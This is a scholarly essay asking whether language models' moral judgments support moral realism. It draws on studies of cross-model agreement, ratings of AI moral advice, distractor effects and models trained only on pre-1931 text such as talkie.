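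Separately trained models can also share an apparent mistake. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) examined how 23 models represent moral virtues and the corresponding vices. In 21 of the models, respect for authority and subversion pointed in broadly similar directions rather than opposite ones, with an average cosine of 0.65 across all 23. The same was true of care and harm in 18 models. This is probably because each virtue shares a topic with its vice, as mocking and comforting do in the invented matrix. The agreement of 21 models is therefore not a good reason to conclude that subversion is morally similar to respect.

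Researchers could get more independent evidence by training models on writing from communities that had little contact with one another, with no document used for more than one model. They could also vary the type of network and the training task, and test the models before anyone had rewarded their answers. If the models still agreed about difficult moral cases, neither shared documents nor developers' preferences would explain the agreement.

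Shared human nature could still explain the agreement between models, since all the writers of their training text would belong to a species that evolved to care for its young and resent cheats. Ramidi and Scharp add that all our data come from creatures with similar brains on a single planet. They suggest testing models in simulated worlds whose structure the researchers know. This would work well for objects and their movements, but to test for morality, somebody would first have to decide which moral facts the simulated world contained, and the test could not show that the decision was right.

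### Agreement among all reasoners

Suppose learners with no human text and nothing like human bodies came to share our views about cruelty and promises. Response-dependence theorists who tie wrongness to human responses would have no particular reason to expect this. Realists who think any careful inquirer can discover moral facts would expect it, but so would Kantian constructivists.

Korsgaard's version of Kantian constructivism starts from what an agent has to accept to act at all. When you act for a reason, you treat your goal as worth pursuing. On her view, the goal's worth depends on your having chosen it by reflection. You must therefore value your own capacity to choose goals, and since other agents have the same capacity, consistency requires you to value it in them too. Deceiving someone into helping you is wrong because it treats their capacity to choose as a mere tool.

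No step in the argument refers to human feelings, a particular culture or a moral fact that exists before the reasoning. If the argument works, it binds Martians and artificial agents as much as people, and all of them should reach the same conclusions if they reason well. A Humean constructivist such as Street does not expect this, because on that view the conclusions depend on what a creature already values. John expects some anti-realists to predict convergence, and the Kantian is therefore one of them.

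Many critics doubt the step from valuing one's own capacity to valuing everyone's. An egoist seems able to say "My choices matter to me and yours matter to you" without contradiction. If the critics are right, Kantians lose their reason for expecting universal agreement, and realists face one fewer rival explanation for it.

The two accounts may also differ about when agreement should appear. If a reasoning agent knew nothing about pain, a Kantian would still expect it to see why deceiving others is wrong, because that follows from agency. A naturalist who identifies wrongness with suffering would expect it to miss most of morality until it learned about suffering. This difference wouldn't distinguish Kantians from realists who think reason alone reveals moral truths, and it is unclear whether any current language model is an agent in Korsgaard's sense.

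Non-naturalists need not predict agreement. If moral facts cause nothing, they can't lead different minds to the same beliefs. Some non-naturalists think that every rational being can grasp basic moral truths, as it can grasp arithmetic, and they should expect agreement. Others may think that moral insight is a special capacity that even a highly intelligent machine could lack, so they can explain a machine's disagreement with us by saying that it lacks this capacity. But if disagreement wouldn't count against their view, agreement can't give it much support.

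### Larger models and the average American

So far, the evidence does not show capable models moving towards ordinary human opinion. Kirgis studied 21 models from six companies and found that the more capable ones were further from human opinion. The models read 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour and rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4. A sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions. In one, a teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

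The models ranked the broad kinds of violation much as people did. But on average they judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely, with the largest gap for loyalty. This shift away from people's judgments appeared within almost every company's range of models, and models from the same company tended to judge similarly.

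This result counts against the idea that a better model of human text gives answers closer to those of a typical person. If the prevailing reactions of Americans determined what is wrong in America, the more capable models would be worse guides to what is wrong there. Someone who thinks idealised responses determine what is wrong could see the change as improvement. So could a realist like Huemer, who thinks moral progress moves in a liberal direction.

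Neither has much support yet, because developers may have caused the change. Kirgis suggests that they reward honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty, and the clustering by company fits this explanation. The study could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. It also relied on questionnaire answers, which post-training could change without much changing a model's internal moral representations.

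Distance from the human average doesn't show that the models disagree with one another, either. Suppose people rate a disloyal act at 2.0 on average, two small models rate it at 1.5 and 2.5, and two large models rate it at 1.0 and 1.1. The large models are further from the human average than the small ones, but much closer to each other. The average may also be a view that nobody holds. If half of a sample rates an act 0 and the other half rates it 4, the average is 2, and every person is as far from it as the scale allows. To judge whether a model is unusual, we would need to compare its distance from the average with that of individual people.

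A better study would test base and post-trained models of several sizes from several companies on the same scenes. If larger base models also moved further from the average, and in the same direction, developers' rewards could not be the whole explanation. The shift might come partly from a better grasp of moral argument, or from the training text, a disproportionate share of which may be written by educated and relatively liberal people.

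## Evidence from models whose judgments improve on human ones

If large models are moving away from average opinion because they have a better grasp of moral argument, some of their disagreements with us may be improvements. This suggests another argument for realism. A language model learns about morality from human writing, much as an artist might copy a portrait without ever meeting the sitter. The copy is unlikely to be a better likeness than the original. So if a model corrects the people whose writing it learned from, and they come to agree with it, it seems to have learned from something other than their responses, and moral facts are the obvious candidate.

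An artist can improve on clumsy portraits of someone without ever meeting them. The average of fifty portraits with different flaws may be quite good. An artist who knows anatomy can see that an elbow bends the wrong way, and one who thinks about light can see that the shadows fall in two directions. A model might similarly improve on our moral judgments by pooling them, by knowing more about the world, or by applying our principles more consistently than we do. Only improvements that none of these explained would suggest that the model had some other source for its moral judgments.

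Realists are also not the only people who expect corrections, since idealised-response theories allow that our present responses are often mistaken.

### What better-placed people would approve of

Roderick Firth gave the classic statement of the ideal observer theory in 1952. On this theory, an act is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer has six traits:

- *Omniscience*: the observer knows every non-moral fact.
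- *Omnipercipience*: the observer can vividly imagine all of those facts, including how each person affected would feel.
- *Disinterestedness*: the observer has no stake in the matter and no favourites.
- *Dispassionateness*: the observer is not angry with, afraid of or in love with anyone involved.
- *Consistency*: the observer judges similar cases alike.
- *Normality*: in every other respect, the observer is an ordinary human being.

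Firth did not include moral facts in what the ideal observer knows, because it would be circular to define rightness by the approval of someone who already knew what was right. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that the observer's attitudes are what make acts right. Kawall also reproduces the philosopher Richard Brandt's list of the theory's merits. One is that it explains why we value advice from knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people, and why we give up earlier opinions that we trace to ignorance or self-interest. A well-informed model that changed our minds would be another adviser of this kind.

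Brandt later developed an account based on informed desires, in which a desire is rational if it survives what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts without anyone telling them what to value. Someone who wants to be a surgeon only because their parents admired surgeons might lose the desire after dwelling on what the work involves. A moral system is likewise rational if people's support for it would survive the process.

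In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) gives a more general definition, on which a thing is valuable if and only if we would value it under ideal conditions. To value something, for Lewis, is to want to want it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would stop does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as we can. Since we rarely do that, we can be wrong about what is valuable, even though Lewis's theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology.

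Lewis first presented this theory in a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), where Michael Smith looked for a standard that would not depend on who "we" happen to be. The people who defended Leningrad in the Second World War could accept that they would have loved Berlin if they had grown up there. Smith argues that people who fight for justice cannot think of justice this way, because they believe it deserves their devotion. He therefore proposes that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if you can relieve someone's pain, doing so is to that extent desirable. Smith admits there may be no valid principles of this kind. In that case, either all judgments that an act is right would be false, or we would have to revise our idea of rightness.

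Street's Humean constructivism holds that moral truths follow from what a person already values, and it doesn't rely on principles that bind every rational creature. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) argue that even "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" follows neither from Ann's own standpoint nor from the standpoint of agents in general. A constructivist presumably needs some way to take the facts of Ann's situation into account. If those facts count, people can make serious mistakes by the standard of their own values, as when someone who values their health takes up smoking without knowing the risks. But on this view, someone whose values consistently favoured cruelty would not be making a mistake by being cruel.

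All these theories allow an adviser to correct us, but they differ on whether the same correction is right for everyone. Giubilini and Savulescu, in *The artificial moral advisor*, describe an AI system that would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer, but would take account of each user's own principles and values. Two users might then receive opposite advice about the same problem. Both answers could be right on Street's view, but at most one could be right on Firth's or Smith's. A model that successfully corrects people therefore fits several theories that reject strong realism, just as a corrected error raised the probability of realism and the idealised-response view equally in the earlier calculation with three hypotheses. A correction would favour realism over these other theories only if they gave us less reason to expect it than realism does.

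### Averaging out noise

Suppose that 25 people judge whether an act is wrong. Each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least 13 of them are, which has a probability of

Σ C(25, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(25 − *k*) ≈ 0.85

where the sum runs over values of *k* from 13 to 25, and C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 25. So the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time, although nobody in the group has any special insight. With 1,000 such judges it would almost never be wrong.

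The gain shrinks when people share their mistakes. Suppose that a common prejudice affects a quarter of the questions, and that each judge is right only 30 per cent of the time on those questions and 70 per cent of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time overall (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7). But the majority of 25 is now right about 98 per cent of the time on the ordinary questions and 2 per cent on the others, or 74 per cent overall. Adding judges can never raise the overall figure above 75 per cent. On the questions that the prejudice affects, the majority does much worse than a single judge.

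A language model can pool judgments by always giving the most probable answer. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who write about an act condemn it. A model that answers in the same proportions will condemn it 60 per cent of the time, like a writer chosen at random, but a model that always gives the most probable answer will condemn it every time, as a majority vote would. Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of language models with the Moral Machine study, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The larger models' choices mostly matched people's overall preferences, but in cases where people were more evenly divided, the models made the same choice almost every time.

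Every account is compatible with the claim that pooling helps. A realist may say that the majority judgment is closer to the moral facts than individual judgments are. An ideal observer theorist may say that it is closer to what the group's members would think if none of them were tired, hurried or annoyed. The calculation works for either meaning of "right", so a model that merely removes noise does not help us choose between these accounts.

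We also cannot remove the remaining errors by polling many models. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten leading models from nine companies judge single acts, and then judge people who had each done two of those acts. The sum of the two acts' scores explained 73 per cent of the variation in the people's scores. But an extreme act counted for more than its own score predicted, and this pattern was more uniform across the models than across human judges. The pattern may be sensible, since we might reasonably think that a murderer's good deeds count for little. But if it is a mistake, polling the ten models would not correct it, because they share it.

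### Better facts and more consistent principles

Many people see nothing wrong with giving a baby a spoonful of honey. A model will advise against it, because honey can contain spores that cause botulism, a paralysing illness, in children under one. Once people learn this, they agree that they shouldn't do it. The model has corrected a moral verdict using only biology and a concern for babies that people already had. Firth's observer would know about the spores too. Corrections of this kind could become very common as models learn more about medicine, economics and the minds of animals. Both realists and response-dependence theorists would expect them.

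Applying principles consistently can also produce verdicts that nobody has given before. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early system called MedEthEx, which learned from one medical ethicist. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, the ethicist said which response was right and rated how strongly each possible response was affected by four duties, which were to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. MedEthEx then looked for a rule that fitted all the ethicist's verdicts and applied it to new cases. It might give better advice than the ethicist would on a bad day. But it was still designed to approximate what that ethicist would say, and it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

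Consistency also does not determine which of two conflicting judgments to give up. Someone who condemns kicking dogs because it hurts them, but sees nothing wrong with keeping hens in tiny cages, can become more consistent by condemning the cages or by tolerating the kicks. Almost everyone who feels the conflict condemns the cages. A realist can explain this by saying that people recognise which judgment is true, and a Humean constructivist by saying that their concern about pain is more central to their values than their indifference to hens. A model needs only information about how strongly people hold each judgment to predict which one they will give up.

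Some kinds of consistency do not even improve a model's judgments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight competing arguments about each dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory, compared them in pairs, and received rewards for the arguments it judged better. Reversing the order of the options in difficult test cases changed its verdict 14.3 per cent of the time before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards.

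But it sided with whichever party to the conflict was telling the story about as often after training (44.0 per cent of the time) as before (45.3 per cent). It also accepted a user's description of a situation uncritically more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. A fable's accepted moral need not be true, and ignoring the order of the options is a very weak kind of consistency. Still, the results show that a model can become more consistent without getting closer to the impartiality that Firth required.

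### High ratings and correct verdicts

Raters often prefer models' moral advice to people's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults pairs of answers to questions about whether and why certain acts were wrong. University students had written one answer in each pair and GPT-4 the other. Raters who did not know the source gave GPT-4's answers higher marks.

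*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray, compares advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column for the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. Nuance was the only measure without a significant difference. An earlier experiment by the same researchers compared a GPT model's explanations with those of ordinary people and found smaller differences in the model's favour. Scientific American quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among those who urge caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

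The title of the Dillion study rightly includes the word *perceived* before "expertise", because ratings measure how advice strikes a reader, and style has a large effect on that. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its writing style. The model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained illustrates how this can happen. Its preferences between arguments agreed fairly well with people's, and of the style features the researchers tracked, its rewards most favoured words such as "must" and "should", so the model learned to use them more.

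Even if every piece of advice were in the same style, we could not use ratings to tell whether a model had improved on its raters. If the raters had never heard of infant botulism, they would probably prefer advice that the honey was a harmless treat. If they shared a moral mistake, advice that repeated it would likewise seem wiser to them than advice that corrected it. Ratings therefore measure something close to people's actual responses, which most response-dependence theorists and all realists regard as fallible.

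Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral competence into five tasks, including picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, and noticing what further information would help. In the first experiment, 590 raters compared six models' answers on each task with the best answers ordinary people had written about 12 published cases. No model did significantly worse than the people on any task. GPT-4o did best at picking out relevant features, where the results imply raters would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time.

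Published cases leave out almost everything that doesn't matter, so the second experiment used 12 new ones that surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out those features. The chance that raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer fell to about 41 per cent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment and did no better than ordinary people on any task. Training in ethics may add little to such judgments, or it may add something that untrained raters don't notice, in which case they might not notice a model's moral insights either.

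Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover. Philosophers had already written such lists for 500 dilemmas, and models' free-form analyses had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of their points. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists from three leading models captured 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. On another set of 100, eleven models produced 5,748 points missing from the philosophers' lists, and the philosophers produced 2,542 missing from the models' lists, counting each comparison between a model and the philosophers separately.

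The additional points might be a source of corrections, but more than two fifths of them concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting workable steps or connecting the reasoning to a conclusion. On harms, benefits and other consequences, the philosophers had slightly more points of their own than the models did. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that a model can do well by listing familiar considerations at length. Zhu and Lazar show convincingly that models can identify what people consider morally relevant, but this doesn't establish whether the models' verdicts are better than people's.

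Direct evidence also shows that some models respond to things that should not matter. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short descriptions or pictures of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences before moral questions. A model might read about a foul smell and then choose between helping and ignoring a hit-and-run victim. In clear cases like this, unpleasant descriptions lowered one small Llama model's average probability of choosing the better act by about 30 percentage points. In a different set of everyday situations, unpleasant descriptions raised a small Gemma model's probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points.

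Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and neither did letting one of them reason first. Most of the models were small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1. Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, who seem to be more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. The models may have learned this weakness from people, but Firth's observer would not condemn a stranger because of a bad smell.

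Shaw and colleagues concede that calling a smell morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgment. Nearly all research of this kind faces the same difficulty. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' ethical competence and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with some reference standard, usually the answers of experts or of people recruited online. A model that disagreed with those answers would lose marks whether it was mistaken or had noticed something everyone else had missed. None of the experiments described here records the kind of case the argument for realism depends on, in which a model rejects a common moral view and people then come to regard that view as a mistake for reasons beyond new facts and greater consistency.

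### Searching for a residue

Researchers could look for such cases by ruling out the ordinary explanations one at a time. Suppose they start with 200 acts on which a model disagrees with a randomly chosen person. Each step in the table, which uses invented numbers, removes some of the disagreements.

| Step | What it removes | Disagreements left |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the one person with the majority of a large sample | Individual slips | 110 |
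| Tell the sample all the relevant facts that the model relied on | Ignorance | 50 |
| Show people where their verdicts conflict with principles they accept | Inconsistency | 20 |
| Reword the cases, reverse the options and add irrelevant details | Verdicts that the model itself does not stick to | 6 |

On the last six acts, the model's verdict stays the same however the researchers put the question, but an informed and consistent majority of people still disagrees with it. Suppose one of these acts is counting aloud past a thousand, and the model's verdict is that this is wrong even when the person is alone, enjoys it and disturbs nobody. That verdict could be a moral insight or a fault in the model.

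Kawall considers the related worry that, for all we know, an ideal observer's reaction to a white lie might depend on the weather on the fifth planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall replies that we have no reason to take this seriously until someone explains why an ideal observer would react that way. It seems fair to require the model to explain its judgments too. If its reasons persuade people, the ideal observer theorist can say that the theory predicted this. If they persuade nobody, we have little reason to doubt the considered judgment of everyone who has thought about the question.

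A realist might appeal instead to the model's record. In the example, the model did not stick to its verdict in 14 of the 200 disagreements. In 180 of the other 186, the majority sided with the model, either immediately or after some information and reflection. We often trust experts with success rates below this 97 per cent on questions that we cannot judge for ourselves. But each success was a case of people agreeing with the model, so the record shows that the model is good at predicting what people will accept on reflection. It failed to predict this for the remaining six acts, which is about the number of mistakes we would expect from any method that is wrong in 3 per cent of cases.

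A model's success in other subjects might provide more independent support for its moral judgments. Readers of a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, debated a proposal to trust AI systems on philosophical questions if their ways of reasoning had proved accurate in areas where people can check the answers. If the same reasoning that led a model to correct predictions in chemistry also led it to condemn counting, we might hesitate before dismissing that judgment. The proposal's author acknowledges the objection that the right way to reason about checkable questions may differ from the right way to reason about uncheckable ones. One reader suggested also asking whether the norms behind the model's reasoning seem plausible in themselves, which is sensible but would again test the model against human judgment.

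The proposal would also work better for some steps in a moral argument than for others. A good track record in chemistry gives us reason to trust a model's calculation of how much pain a practice causes, and a good track record in mathematics gives us reason to trust its proof that two principles conflict. Neither record obviously supports the model's starting points, such as the claim that pain matters. The earlier steps in the experiment dealt with facts about pain and with inconsistency, so any disagreement that remained would probably concern a starting point.

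### Whether ideal observers could be mistaken

Even if we could establish that the model was right about the six acts, we would still not know what it had insight into. The people who rejected its verdicts were informed and careful, but they were not ideal observers, because nobody knows every fact or can vividly imagine every life that an act affects. Kawall points out that we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. A model might similarly predict an ideal observer's reactions without being an ideal observer, and it might do this better than any human. The ideal observer theorist can therefore accept the six verdicts and say that ideal observers would share them.

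Evidence would favour strong realism only if it showed that an act was wrong even though ideal observers would approve of it. Some realists think ideal observers never make mistakes, so they expect the same observations as ideal observer theorists and cannot point to such an act. Others think ideal observers might be mistaken and so expect something different, but it is hard to see how anyone could observe the difference.

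Suppose an observer has all of Firth's traits and approves of counting past a thousand. To show that the observer is mistaken, we would need evidence that the act is wrong. A non-moral fact, such as an unnoticed harm, wouldn't help, because the observer already knows about it and approves anyway. The observer also knows if other people or models condemn the act, and their condemnation may come from ignorance or bias that the observer doesn't have. The only evidence left is the wrongness itself, and we would need a way to detect it that didn't rely on anybody's judgment.

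Naturalists might claim to have such a way. If wrongness is the causing of needless suffering, we can measure suffering without asking anyone what is wrong. Suppose fully informed and impartial people still approved of a harsh punishment that deterred no one, because they thought the criminal deserved it. The naturalist could point to the suffering and say these people approved of something wrong. A model whose "wrong" pattern tracked the suffering and not the approval would seem to match the naturalist's judgment.

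The two theories disagree about which acts are wrong, but the observations favour neither. Both sides accept that the criminal suffers, that informed people approve of the punishment, and that the model's pattern follows the suffering. They disagree about whether the suffering makes the punishment wrong despite the approval. The naturalist, who thinks it does, would probably appeal to our considered judgments about other cases, but an ideal observer theorist would say that those judgments are evidence of how ideal observers would respond.

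A realist can still argue that a difference can be real without being observable. In the same discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one reader mentions stars that have passed beyond the edge of the observable universe. Nobody will ever see them again, but we have good reason to think they still exist, because our best physical theory implies that nothing special happens to a star when it moves out of our sight. Similarly, the best overall theory of morality might imply that ideal observers could be mistaken, even if nobody could ever identify one who was.

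We trust the theory about distant stars because it correctly predicted many observations that competing theories got wrong. Strong realism has no similar record of successful predictions that the ideal observer theory failed to make, and models that correct human errors do not provide one. Its advocates have to rely instead on philosophical arguments like those that grew out of Plato's *Euthyphro*.

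## Evidence from models trained only on old texts

People have changed their minds about many moral questions. Researchers could train a model only on text from before one of these changes and see whether it represents as wrong something that people accepted then but later generations condemned. If it did, it could not have copied that judgment from those later generations, provided that none of their writing was in the training text. Researchers could also wait for a model to reject a moral view that most people hold now and see whether people later agree with it, but this might take decades.

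In 1930, for example, English law did not count a husband forcing sex on his wife as rape, and the courts kept that rule until 1991. A model trained on text from before 1931 might still group such an act with assault. The online essay *Value learning for moral essentialists* describes how something like this could happen. An AI system that had learned a list of the rules people follow would become outdated along with the rules, but one that had learned the intuitions and dispositions behind people's judgments might become an abolitionist if someone sent it back to the 1700s. A reader of the essay comments that realists will expect an AI system's values to converge whatever it learns from, while anti-realists will expect the input to matter a lot. But realists who doubt that anyone can find out the moral facts have no reason to expect convergence.

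### Random walks and arcs of history

The test is a new version of an old argument that moral progress supports realism. Huemer, for instance, takes the spread of liberal values as a sign that people are slowly recognising moral truths. But every generation will find that history has moved toward its own values, because it judges history by those values.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, tries to turn this dispute into an empirical one. Imagine that a culture's values consist of 26 settings, each between −1 and +1. One setting might be for racial equality and another for sexual purity. On the Random Walk Theory, the settings shift by chance. On the Arc of History Theory, they tend to move towards the objectively best values, with some setbacks. We can write the two theories for a single setting *x* as

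random walk: *x*(next) = *x*(now) + chance

arc of history: *x*(next) = *x*(now) + *k*(*m* − *x*(now)) + chance

where *m* is the value that attracts cultures and *k* is the strength of the attraction. If *m* is 0.8 and *k* is 0.2, a culture that starts at −0.6 will on average move to −0.32, then −0.10, then 0.08. On a random walk, its expected position stays at −0.6. Over many cultures and centuries, the arc theory predicts values that societies rarely abandon once they hold them, and the random walk predicts trends that run in both directions.

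A model trained only on old texts could add evidence to this historical survey. If the next change in a culture's values is pure chance, earlier writing contains no information about it, and a model could predict it only by luck. But if something is already pulling people towards *m*, its influence might appear in their writing before majority opinion changes. Regularly predicting moral changes from old texts would therefore be evidence against a pure random walk.

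It would not show that *m* is a moral fact, because the second equation works equally well if *m* is just the point that creatures with human emotions tend to reach once they can read, travel and argue with strangers.

### The models that exist

Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1930 does not work well. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that showing a current model examples of period prose did not make it write consistently in period style. Further training on such prose produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *Vintage Large Language Models* (Evans) compares this to testing a trading strategy on past prices.

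The best known of these models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 and describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's output described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." The developers also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, so differences between the two should come from their training text. But the texts differ in quality as well as date. When Levine and colleagues trained models on raw machine transcriptions of old pages, the models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning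 raised this to about 70 per cent.

Researchers at the University of Zurich have built a family of smaller models called Ranke-4B, which have 4 billion weights and were trained on 80 billion tokens of text. A summary on daily.dev gives their cut-off dates as 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, reports that models of this kind reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgments more reliably than prompted modern models do. With several cut-off dates, researchers can see when a verdict first appears. For recent changes in opinion, *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a series with monthly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024, when pollsters regularly asked people about moral questions.

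*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers a much longer period, with a small and a large model for each of nine centuries, from the 13th to the 21st. But Qiu and colleagues made these models by giving Meta's Llama 3 further training on old texts, and Llama 3 had already been trained on the modern web. The training data behind the "13th-century" model therefore included text about the civil rights movement. This matters less for ProgressGym's purpose, which is to test whether algorithms can follow changing human values and predict the next century's, but it rules the models out for a test that requires models trained without later text.

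### What talkie calls good and bad

The most detailed evidence about talkie's moral outputs comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 British and American adults talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and guessed the model's moral verdicts. Both groups initially believed that people valued kindness and honesty more a century ago than they do now. This belief disappeared among those who talked to talkie.

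To prepare the guessing task, the researchers had both models complete sentences about 12 contested subjects, including contraception, euthanasia and married women's paid work. They ran each sentence 25 times and generally used each model's most frequent answer. Talkie's answer was "justifiable" for both the death penalty for murder and spanking a child who misbehaves. Its answer for marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony. The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the 12 subjects.

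Eight of the sentences came from old Gallup polls, so the researchers could compare talkie's verdicts with the majority answer in the earliest available poll. The verdicts matched the majority answer on five of the eight, or five of seven if we leave out abortion, where the poll asked about a specific case but the sentence was general. Neither figure is impressive, since coin tosses would match at least five of eight about 36 per cent of the time, and at least five of seven about 23 per cent of the time.

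Even eight matches out of eight would not have shown that talkie's answers reflect public opinion in 1930. Gallup first asked these questions between 1936 and 1969, after talkie's text ends. The people who wrote and published that text were also better educated and better connected than the general population, and libraries kept only some of what they wrote. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the matches as evidence about the model's "voice", the outlook its answers express, rather than about what people of the period believed. For the same reason, a mismatch may mean only that writers disagreed with the rest of the population, not that talkie's answers were ahead of their time.

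The voice also combines several generations. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, reports that talkie's training text runs from 1831 to 1930 and that the model is only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade. A mild verdict from talkie could be an average of severe judgments from the 1840s and lenient ones from the 1920s.

People who talked to talkie often noticed that it endorsed equality in general but made judgments about particular groups that were inconsistent with that principle. A model that applied the principle more consistently could therefore reach some moral judgments that became common only after its training texts were written.

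These findings all concern talkie's output. No published study appears to have looked for moral directions inside talkie, Ranke-4B or any similar model. That is unfortunate, because a model trained to predict the text of 1930 will usually give the moral verdicts of 1930 when asked, so any disagreement with its period might be easier to find in its activations.

### Acts to test and acts to compare

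Researchers could look for such a disagreement by computing a direction for "wrong" from acts that both periods judge alike, such as theft, which both condemn, and gardening, which both accept. Suppose the condemned acts average 4 along this direction and the accepted ones average 0. If forced sex in marriage scored 2.6 in the old model, it would be closer to the condemned acts, even if the model's answers described it as permissible.

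That score might only reflect the wife's distress, so the researchers would also need to test distressing acts that people in both periods accepted, such as setting a child's broken arm. If these also scored about 2.6, we would learn only that the model represents distress, which nobody doubts.

The choice of disputed acts matters just as much. If researchers tested only acts that people later came to condemn, a model that disapproved of nearly everything would appear to predict later opinion well. They should include an equal number of acts that people condemned in 1930 and later accepted, such as interracial marriage. Cases where opinion changed direction would also help. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people whom the state considered unfit, and the practice was spreading. Someone projecting that trend forward would have expected approval to keep growing.

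Slavery is a poor example for this purpose, though it is the most common one. Crooked Timber's *Anti-presentism = anti-wokeism?* (2023) argues that slavery was never generally accepted in modern history. Even John Locke, an enslaver, used anti-slavery language against defenders of absolute monarchy. A model trained on English text up to 1800 could condemn slavery by repeating what many people had already written.

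### Later text and early dissenters

Later writing gets into old collections when, for example, a library holds a 1925 book in a 1960 edition with a new preface, or catalogues a book under the wrong date. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its developers used a classifier to filter out later material. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *A Language Model from 1913* that their model, TypewriterLM, had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced it to a long-running series that passed their filter because its recorded date was the year the series began.

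One way to check for leaks is to measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of events from different years:

surprise = −log₂ *P*(text) / length of the text in bytes

*P*(text) is the probability that the model gives to the description. For talkie, surprise rises after 1930, as expected. Luo and colleagues also asked models directly about historical events. By their more generous standard, the chat version of talkie showed knowledge of 0.9 per cent of events after its cut-off, but only 53 per cent of those before it. A model's failure to recall a later event is therefore weak evidence that the event was missing from its training data.

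Luo and colleagues warn that leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts. A description of the United Nations must have been written after 1900, but a sentence saying that a husband must not force himself on his wife could come from any century, so its content doesn't show whether it is modern. Researchers could train copies of the model with known amounts of later moral writing mixed in, to see how much produces the score they observed. If one modern document in a million is enough, the original result means very little. Researchers should also test the base model, because talkie's developers used Claude to judge answers while training the chat version and acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits.

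Early dissenters are a problem even if every text in the collection is correctly dated. John Stuart Mill condemned forced sex in marriage in 1869, and a model trained on his work could have learned that verdict from him. Researchers should therefore train a second model on the same text without Mill and others who agreed with him. Deleting their books would not be enough, because their opponents quoted and answered them. Yakura and colleagues foresee a similar difficulty in training a model on text up to 1950 that leaves out the Second World War. Nearly all text from those years refers to the war, so researchers would have to construct the collection rather than filter existing text.

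Dissent also looks more common in library collections than it was. Evans calls this a "shadow of the future on past data", because what we store depends on what we care about. Later readers agreed with Mill and kept his work in print, while thousands of complacent sermons about marriage were pulped.

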